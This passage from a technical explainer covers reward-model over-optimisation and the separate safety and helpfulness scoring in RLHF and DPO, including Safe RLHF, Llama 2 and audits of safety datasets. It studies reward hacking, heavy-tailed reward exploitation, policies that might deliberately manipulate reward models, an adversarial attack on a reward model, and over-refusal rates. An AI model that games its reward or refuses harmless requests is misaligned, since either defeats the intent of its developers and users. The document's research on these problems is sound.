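In the example, a policy that moves to d = 9 in one round ends with a gold reward of 1.1. Two rounds of 4.5 would each stop near the peak, for a total of 3.6. The two-round total is calculated, as Gao and colleagues did not run the rounds. The calculation supports Anthropic's weekly cycle of new comparisons, which covered only helpfulness.

### A gold standard that is also a model

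The main weakness of this evidence for safety training is the gold model, which scores general quality on ordinary instructions and wasn't designed to measure harm. It also makes mistakes. Of 30,000 responses to the riddle, the one the proxy scored highest described a pothole as a structural weakness that damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored that response 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

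Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. They also worried that reward models are too similar to one another for the results to carry over to human labels. The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they could share errors that comparing their scores would not reveal, as could Anthropic's two reward models.

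The curves also show averages, which can hide rare harm. One catastrophic response in 10,000, scored at −50, would lower the average by only 0.005.

Even the average harm score could peak at a different KL divergence from the overall gold score. Anthropic had found one policy over-optimising harmlessness while it was still learning to be helpful. If β were 0.5 for harmlessness and 0.4 for helpfulness, with α at 1 for both, harmlessness would peak at a KL divergence of about 7 and helpfulness at about 20. A single gold score for overall quality would peak somewhere in between and would not show that harmlessness had started to fall while helpfulness was still rising.

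Policies in 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable systems might learn to do so, and warned that their formulas could then fail.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two variants with different losses. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. For each method, they tried seven values of β, here the KL coefficient in the DPO loss. In place of the gold reward, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the resulting summaries with human-written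 ones.

The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. With loose KL settings, the models were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so stopping after a single pass, a common precaution against overfitting in reward models, would have been too late. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, but the IPO result suggests that the choice of loss can make a large difference.

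Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

Ordinary training statistics were not useful for detecting over-optimisation early. A DPO policy's implicit scores can be used to predict which of two responses people preferred, but the accuracy of those predictions was almost unrelated to the win rate.

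Rafailov and colleagues attributed the deterioration to how little the preference pairs constrain the model. If two labellers judge the responses to the email question from earlier, and one prefers A while the other prefers B, the DPO loss is lowest when training changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. The loss is just as low if both probabilities shrink almost to zero and a third response, which no labeller has seen, becomes likely instead. Real datasets contain far more pairs, but they still cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. Raheja and Pochhi also note that DPO's link to a KL limit holds only at the exact solution, and the loss does not enforce the limit during training.

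The researchers saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. This makes the finding more relevant to safety training, though a single win rate does not distinguish harmful answers from unhelpful ones.

### How much more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues had left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

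$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

When K is small, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use everything in the data. Once K exceeds log M, the limit comes from the data, and moving the policy further cannot raise it.

Their proof uses a simplified world in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a fraction p of these responses are relevant. The starting policy's choice among them doesn't depend on their rewards, and neither does the researchers' choice of which pairs to compare. Δ is the trained policy's average gain over the starting policy.

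The first half of the proof limits what a policy can gain by moving a given distance. A standard inequality from information theory gives, for every positive number t,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). To raise its average reward, a policy has to make high-reward responses more likely. When rewards are normally distributed, the highest ones are so rare that each further gain in the average requires more KL divergence than the last.

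The second half limits what the data can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Every other response is a gamble with an average reward, so the best a policy can do is choose the best relevant response among those compared. There are about 2pM of these. The highest of N normally distributed rewards is, on average, no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Putting the two limits together and handling small numbers carefully gives

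$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

No method of fitting a proxy can beat this bound under the stated assumptions. Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come close to it. With 5,000 comparisons, for example, researchers can compare every pair among 100 responses and recover their full ranking. A policy that uses such a ranking gets within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large. Noisy labels leave the growth rate unchanged, but more noise can lower the guaranteed gain.

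The team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired the responses, and trained proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, with best-of-n and a second method. The second method reweights the sampled responses using the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

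The peak gold reward rose almost linearly with √(log M). R², the share of the variation that a fitted line explains, was between 0.97 and 0.99 with noiseless labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 when noise changed a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Growth in proportion to log M was harder to rule out because, for the smallest proxy, it fitted about as well as √(log M), and slightly better with noisy labels. The two are difficult to tell apart because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range tested.

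Either way, the returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the theoretical ceiling by a factor of about 1.4 (√2). Doubling the ceiling from the same starting point would take a trillion comparisons. These figures ignore p. If only one response in a hundred were relevant to a given prompt, going from a thousand to a million would raise the ceiling by a factor of about 1.8. If we ignore p again, Anthropic's move from 44,000 human comparisons of harm to 182,831 AI comparisons would have raised the ceiling by only 6%, if the labels were equally good.

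The law also implies that the KL budget should grow with log(pM), so a thousandfold increase in data justifies adding about 7 to it. With best-of-n, n can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The team never tested as many as a million comparisons, and they used neither human labels nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The law also assumes that researchers choose comparisons without looking for the proxy's errors. If they seek out responses that the proxy overrates, as Anthropic did for helpfulness in its weekly cycle, each comparison could improve the proxy more than the law implies.

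### When a KL limit does not protect

That proof assumes that extreme rewards are extremely rare, so a small KL budget guarantees a small change in average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed what happens without that assumption. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and examines how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential in x, and light-tailed otherwise.

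Suppose the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x. The chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a billion, and responses above that level average 1,500. If a trained policy produces one of them once in 100 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by about 15, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15. If it instead produces a response with a reward above 10,000 once in 1,000 times, the average again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.02. By producing ever rarer responses with ever larger reward errors, the policy can keep its high average while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

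This trick fails with a light tail. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x), both versions would have a KL divergence of about 10, because the extreme responses would start out so improbable that producing them even occasionally would require a large divergence.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy's true quality may not improve at all. More worrying for safety, the policy can behave normally in 999 of 1,000 responses and dangerously in the other one, and this won't necessarily show up in either the KL divergence or the average true quality.

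Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true value without limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of sequences, some random and some from a chatbot. Most of the scores looked approximately normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

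Light tails and independent errors should have prevented the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues concluded that the errors are probably not independent of quality. They gave an example in which the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors about middling ones. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, and strong optimisation selects these over the good ones.

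*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of reversal in best-of-n. Suppose correct answers have a higher average score, μ_c, than wrong ones, μ_w, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, with a standard deviation σ_w larger than σ_c. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

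$$n^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this happens at about n = 260. The same arithmetic would apply to safe and unsafe responses. If a reward model usually scores safe responses higher, but its scores for unsafe ones vary more, using it to pick from ten candidates could make a system safer, while using it to pick from ten thousand could make the system more dangerous.

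Kwa and colleagues had warned that a stronger search might still find heavy tails in reward models. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) attacked a reward model with unusual token sequences and found that its scores became heavy-tailed. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell. Replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which can penalise large increases in a response's probability more heavily, reduced both the extreme scores and the later fall in gold reward. The attack searched deliberately for such sequences, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training would find them.

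## Separate scores for safety and helpfulness in Llama 2 and Safe RLHF

When responses get a single score, high helpfulness can offset harm. Suppose a developer adds each response's helpfulness and safety scores. In the email example, the break-in instructions might get 4 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, a total of 1, while the refusal gets 0 for both. Training would then favour the instructions. Doubling the weight on safety lowers their total to −2, but more thorough instructions with a helpfulness score of 7 would again outscore the refusal. A much larger weight would prevent that too, but the policy would then learn to refuse harmless questions whenever a good answer's safety score fell slightly below zero. A reward model fitted to overall preferences has the same weakness, except that the weight is implicit in the labellers' choices.

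Two projects from 2023 scored safety and helpfulness separately. Meta trained a reward model for each when building Llama 2-Chat, the chatbot version of its open language models, and wrote a rule for choosing which score to use. Safe RLHF, from Peking University, trained a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit. OpenAI later tried multiplying the two scores.

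### How Meta collected its comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes separate annotation guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, chose one, and graded how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. For safety, they wrote adversarial prompts and chose the safer response.

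For each safety comparison, Meta also recorded which responses were safe. Only the chosen response was safe in 18% of comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and neither was safe in 35%. Meta left out every comparison where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer the safer response. This probably removed some mistakes, but it also removed any case where the annotator was right and the safety label was wrong.

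Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected new comparisons every week. Before each new round of training, they collected comparisons of the latest version's responses to keep the reward models accurate as Llama 2-Chat changed. Anthropic had done this only for helpfulness, but Meta did it for safety too. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in total.

### Two reward models and a margin in the loss

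Both reward models started as copies of the chat model, so that they had the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the policy could fail to recognise false statements and reward them. The safety reward model was trained on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in. This mixture was especially useful for comparing two safe responses.

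Meta added a term m to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

The value of m depends on the annotator's grade and is largest for "significantly better". Suppose m is 1 and the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher. The margin raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, the same loss that equal scores would give without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Adding the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on clear-cut comparisons.

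The extra term also changes what a score difference means. If labellers prefer one response 73% of the time, the usual loss is lowest at a score difference of 1. With m = 1, it is lowest at a difference of 2, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to 88%. Constitutional AI, by contrast, had clamped its labels to keep score differences small. Despite the extra term, Touvron and colleagues found their scores well calibrated against the ratings three annotators gave individual answers on a seven-point scale.

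On comparisons held out from Meta's safety data, the two reward models were accurate at these rates:

| Annotator's grade | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| All | 64.5% | 62.8% |

The overall difference is small, partly because the helpfulness reward model had also trained on some safety comparisons. But in the clearest cases, the safety reward model made little more than half as many mistakes as the helpfulness reward model. The helpfulness reward model had a bigger advantage on helpfulness comparisons, with 63.2% accuracy against 56.2%.

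### The threshold of 0.15

During PPO, Meta used the following rule to combine the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both of which lie between 0 and 1:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The tag marks prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. If the email question is tagged, only the safety score counts, so making the break-in instructions more thorough doesn't raise the reward. If a prompt is untagged, the safety score still decides the reward when it is below 0.15. Above 0.15, only the helpfulness score counts, so making the response safer doesn't raise the reward. For example, an untagged response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 receives 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14.

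A ranking loss does not determine where such a threshold should lie, so Touvron and colleagues checked theirs against labelled responses from the safety test set. At a threshold of 0.15, 89% of the responses below it were unsafe (precision), and it caught 55% of all unsafe responses (recall). A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe responses, but it would also have overridden the helpfulness score for a larger number of safe ones. Missing the other 45% does not matter on tagged prompts, where the safety score always applies, but on untagged prompts those responses would receive the helpfulness score.

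Precision also depends on how common unsafe responses are, and they made up about 44% of the responses in Meta's safety comparisons. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe responses. If that error rate held on ordinary prompts, where perhaps one response in a hundred is unsafe, about nine in ten flagged responses would be safe. The real proportion is probably lower, since safe answers to ordinary questions should be easier to recognise than safe answers to adversarial ones.

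### Why Meta normalised the scores

Before applying the KL penalty, Touvron and colleagues reversed the sigmoid function that had squeezed the combined scores between 0 and 1. This turns nearly equal scores, such as 0.99 and 0.999, into 4.6 and 6.9. They then "whitened" the scores, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They found that this made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty.

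The balance matters because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Meta replaced its reward models repeatedly, and the extra term in the loss tends to spread scores out. If one week's scores were spread twice as widely as the last week's, the policy could have moved much further from its starting point with the same β. Whitening prevents this by keeping the spread constant. Meta set β at 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

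### Checks for over-optimisation and over-refusal

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. At first, it fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, and it later added PPO. The third version was trained only on the second version's samples and became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this.

To look for over-optimisation, the researchers also scored responses with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. They saw no divergence between its scores and those of their own reward models, and suggested that the frequent updates might be the reason. As with Anthropic's pair of reward models, this check would miss errors that the models shared, and Meta's own reward models had also been trained partly on public data.

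In another experiment, the researchers held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and varied the safety data from none to about 100,000. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the lowest scores gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. These scores came from Meta's own reward models. Wrongful refusals, measured using a separate classifier, also became more common as safety data increased. Even with all the safety data, they affected only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but the rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

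### How PKU-SafeRLHF was annotated

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of judgement about the same responses. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and labelled it unsafe if it posed a risk in any category and safe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the email example, the response with break-in instructions is labelled unsafe but ranks higher for helpfulness, while the refusal is labelled safe and ranks higher for harmlessness.

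The researchers worked with an annotation firm instead of an online marketplace. Of about 200 candidates, they kept 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. They also checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of those labels. Anthropic had never filtered its workers by agreement.

Separating the two questions made annotators more consistent. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. A policy trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. The annotations became the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels other researchers later audited.

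### A cost model with a fixed zero

Dai and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model to the helpfulness rankings. They fitted a cost model C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores, to the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its loss is

$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(x,y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big),$$

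where s is +1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for one with a safe label.

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the other two make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Suppose the break-in instructions have a cost of 0.5 and the refusal has a cost of −0.5. The three terms are then 0.31, 0.47 and 0.47, for a total of 1.26. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the first term at 0.31 and reduces the second almost to zero, but the third rises to 9.5 because the refusal now has a positive cost despite its safe label. Subtracting 10 from both original costs instead raises the second term to 9.5.

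Dai and colleagues justified these terms by imagining a response $y_0$ exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. An unsafe label then means that a response is more harmful than $y_0$, and the Bradley–Terry probability of that judgement is

$$\sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

A cost of 0 therefore predicts an even chance of an unsafe label, and a cost of 2 predicts an 88% chance. Using both rankings and safety labels solves the problem of two responses that both give working break-in instructions. The ranking gives the milder response a lower cost, and the labels push both costs above zero.

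Like a margin, a cost reflects how confident labellers would be, not how serious the harm is. The rankings add some information that the labels lack. When Safe RLHF used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less.

### From a limit to a penalty

Ideally, the policy would maximise average helpfulness R, with C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response it could give to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

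$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

The constant d makes the limit stricter. If d is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

They turned the limit into a penalty with a standard technique, the Lagrangian method. The penalty's weight, λ, is called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\, J_C(\pi)\Big).$$

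If a policy exceeds the limit, J_C is positive, and a large enough λ can make the expression in brackets as low as you like. If the policy stays within the limit, λ = 0 gives the lowest value, which is the average helpfulness. The best policy is therefore the most helpful one that stays within the limit.

Training alternates between the policy and λ. With λ held fixed, PPO trains the policy to maximise (R − λC)/(1 + λ), together with a KL penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the two weights adding up to 1, so λ = 1 weights helpfulness and cost equally and λ = 9 gives 90% of the weight to cost. The algorithm then updates λ:

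$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\pi_k).$$

The derivative of λJ_C with respect to ln λ is λJ_C, so this update is a gradient ascent step on the penalty term with step size α. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. The update raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

### Why λ can overshoot

λ keeps rising for as long as the policy breaks the limit, so it is at its highest when the policy first complies. It then goes on pushing the policy toward safer responses, including needless refusals, until it has had time to fall. As it falls, helpfulness regains weight, the average cost can climb above the limit again, and the cycle repeats. Dai and colleagues estimated the average cost with a moving average over recent responses. This smooths out random variation, but it also delays λ's reaction.

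Each step is also proportional to λ, so λ changes more slowly when it is small. With α = 0.01 and an average cost that stays 5 points above the limit, λ would rise from 1 to 1.9 in ten updates and to about 16 in twenty. In practice, the cost should fall as λ grows, which would prevent such an extreme rise. If λ had already fallen to 0.1, twenty updates at the same cost would raise it only to 0.11. A policy that has been safe for a long time could therefore produce unsafe responses for a while before the penalty grew large enough to discourage them.

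### Three rounds of training

The team applied the method three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. Each round used new responses, annotations, reward models and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, the team also attacked the latest policy to find prompts that still produced harmful responses.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | α | Cost model's accuracy on safety labels |
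|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 85.9% |

The cost model was less accurate after the first round, probably because the new prompts and a better-trained policy produced responses that were harder to classify.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. According to the team's own scoring models, costs fell sharply in the first round, and fewer responses had costs above zero in the second. The third round mainly improved helpfulness, which Dai and colleagues attributed to λ, because the penalty shrinks once the policy is within the limit. Ratings from human comparisons predict that people would prefer the final policy to Alpaca-7B about 80% of the time for harmlessness and 89% for helpfulness.

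The researchers also compared the method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. This is a little surprising, because once λ settles, the policy maximises the same objective as it would with a fixed weight of that size. Safe RLHF may have done better because the weight changed during training, or because λ settled at a value the researchers did not try as a fixed weight.

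### What an average hides

Suppose the cost model scores nine responses at −1 each and a tenth at +8. The average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0, although labellers would almost certainly call the tenth response unsafe. A stricter limit does not solve the problem. With nine responses at −5 and one at +8, the average is −3.7, which satisfies the limit of −3 used in the later rounds.

How strict the limit is also depends on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts are harmless questions whose answers have a cost of −10, the answers to the other half could have a cost of +9 on average and the policy would still meet the limit. Adding harmless prompts therefore allows more harmful answers to the other prompts, even if the limit stays the same.

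Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, called this problem "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started with a policy whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with max(C, 0), so safe responses count as 0 and cannot offset unsafe ones. In the first example, the average becomes 0.8 instead of −0.1, and the policy no longer meets the limit.

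RePO trains the policy for helpfulness on all responses, and also for lower cost on unsafe ones. Its λ grows with the average of max(C, 0) and never decreases, so it cannot oscillate. Peng and colleagues capped λ to stop it from growing too large, so a sufficiently helpful response can still make up for its harm.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. These are the results for Alpaca-7B:

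| Method | Average cost | Safe responses (cost model) | Safe responses (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |

The average costs of Safe RLHF and RePO are close. Safe RLHF's average was far below zero, but 9.4% of its responses had a cost above zero and so counted as unsafe, compared with 3.9% for RePO. These figures probably overstate RePO's safety, because it was trained against the same cost model. GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts and rated fewer of them safe for every method, but it also ranked RePO first. On the newer Llama 3.2-3B, RePO again produced the most safe responses, 68.6% according to GPT-4, compared with 45.9% for Safe RLHF.

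### Guarantees and tail risk

A policy can appear to satisfy an average limit by luck if developers test it on too few responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed this with a method called HC-RLHF. It trains the policy under a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost. A separate test on n held-out prompts then calculates an upper bound,

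$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where C̄ is the average cost, s is the standard deviation, and t depends on the required confidence. If U is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. Under the test's statistical assumptions, the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost breaks the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

In 30 trials with a small model, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, a run of 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. In a single trial on another model, with five limits between 0 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

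The guarantee still applies only to an average. A policy that produces nine responses that score −1 for every one that scores +8 has a standard deviation of 2.7. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, U is about −0.05, so the policy passes. With 1,000 prompts, U is just above zero and the policy fails. So more data makes it easier to certify a policy that is dangerous one time in ten. Chittepu and colleagues also left out the two classification terms when they trained their cost model, so nothing in its loss made zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training.

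Another approach uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that maximises this average instead of the overall one. For the ten responses above, the worst tenth has an average cost of +8, so a limit on that average would reject the policy. But low-cost responses can still offset a high-cost one within the worst tenth. If one response in a hundred has a cost of +8 and the rest have a cost of −1, the worst tenth averages −0.1 and the policy passes.

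*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. Its standard, first-order stochastic dominance, requires that for every threshold t,

$$P(C_{\pi} > t) \le P(C_{\mathrm{ref}} > t).$$

If the reference model's responses never exceed a cost of 5, the trained policy can't produce even rare responses with a cost of 8, however safe its other responses are. But this condition offers little protection when the reference model is itself unsafe. Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses more than half the time, so a policy could satisfy the condition and still be very unsafe.

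### Fixed penalties and constrained DPO

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing Safe RLHF's changing λ with a fixed penalty, which avoids oscillation. The developer then has to choose the size of the penalty in advance, which Dai and colleagues had tried to avoid. A fixed weight on the cost C itself also rewards a safe response for becoming even safer, which encourages needless refusals. Applying the weight to max(C, 0) instead avoids this problem because every safe response then gets a penalty of zero.

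Other researchers have added safety to DPO. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) started from Safe RLHF's objective. Its method still adjusts the balance between helpfulness and safety by gradient descent, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. SafeDPO, a more recent method, skips this step and trains the policy in a single stage. It needs only preference pairs in which each response is labeled safe or unsafe. *Suan* (2026) also defines SafeDPO using this format.

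*BSO* (2026) describes how SafeDPO swaps the two responses in a pair before training if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. Meta had discarded such pairs. SafeDPO then adds a margin to the DPO loss for every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, much as Meta did for strong preferences. *BSO* points out that this margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the constrained objective.

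Swapping cannot help when both responses are unsafe, as they were in 35% of Meta's safety comparisons. Swapping also gives each safety label more influence. If an annotator correctly prefers a refusal to a set of break-in instructions but the two safety labels are the wrong way round, SafeDPO reverses the pair and trains the policy to give the instructions.

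## Wrong and ambiguous labels in two public safety datasets

Many research groups reuse two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, because harm labels are expensive to collect. A May 2026 audit of both concluded that few of their pairs were fit for teaching a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted to train models with DPO on pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to classify every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF, under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 10,931 of all the pairs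 (11.8%) had both a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, and the researchers released these as a new dataset called PiKacHHU.

### What the audit counted

Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted". Their published percentages imply something milder. Simple subtraction gives the share of each combination of verdicts:

| Judge's verdicts | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
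|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains pairs that the judge would have reversed, and they make up about three in a thousand pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. The annotators ranked responses by harmlessness, so they were right to label the milder of two sets of break-in instructions as safer. The label misleads only when a developer reads "safer" as "safe". The annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and Safe RLHF used these labels to train its cost model to place zero at the boundary between the two. A developer who keeps only the ranking discards the safe/unsafe labels.

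The harm from this misreading depends on the training method. A Bradley–Terry reward model can still learn which of two unsafe responses is worse. Supervised fine-tuning, which often comes before DPO, would teach a model to imitate the chosen responses, most of which are unsafe.

In the typical HH-RLHF pair, both responses are safe. Kumar and colleagues say this is because "rejected" means less helpful, not less safe. That is true of the helpfulness comparisons, which made up 73% of those Anthropic described in April 2022. For example, a worker who asked for a recipe and preferred the clearer answer labelled the pair correctly. In the red-teaming comparisons, however, the rejected response is the more harmful one. The audit gives one figure for both kinds of comparison, so it is weak evidence of how well the workers recognised harm.

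In one example from the audit, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a refusal. Neither reveals the address, so the worker may not have misjudged the harm. But a model trained on many such pairs would learn to sound willing when it should refuse.

The results also depend on a single judge, GPT-4o-mini. Two of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing its verdicts, which matched their labels on 93%. In 13 of its 14 errors, it judged a harmful response safe. It had judged 100 of the responses safe, so 13% of those verdicts were wrong. At that rate, about 1,400 of the chosen responses in PiKacHHU would still be unsafe. The true number could be quite different, because the 200 responses came from newer models answering dangerous requests, not from the two datasets. Three other judges matched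 the researchers' labels less often, with Claude Sonnet 5 lowest at 82%, so another judge could have kept a noticeably different set of pairs.

Kumar and colleagues trained all the models in their main experiments on the filtered data, so their results do not measure how much the filtering improved safety.

### Slips, disagreements and mismatched questions

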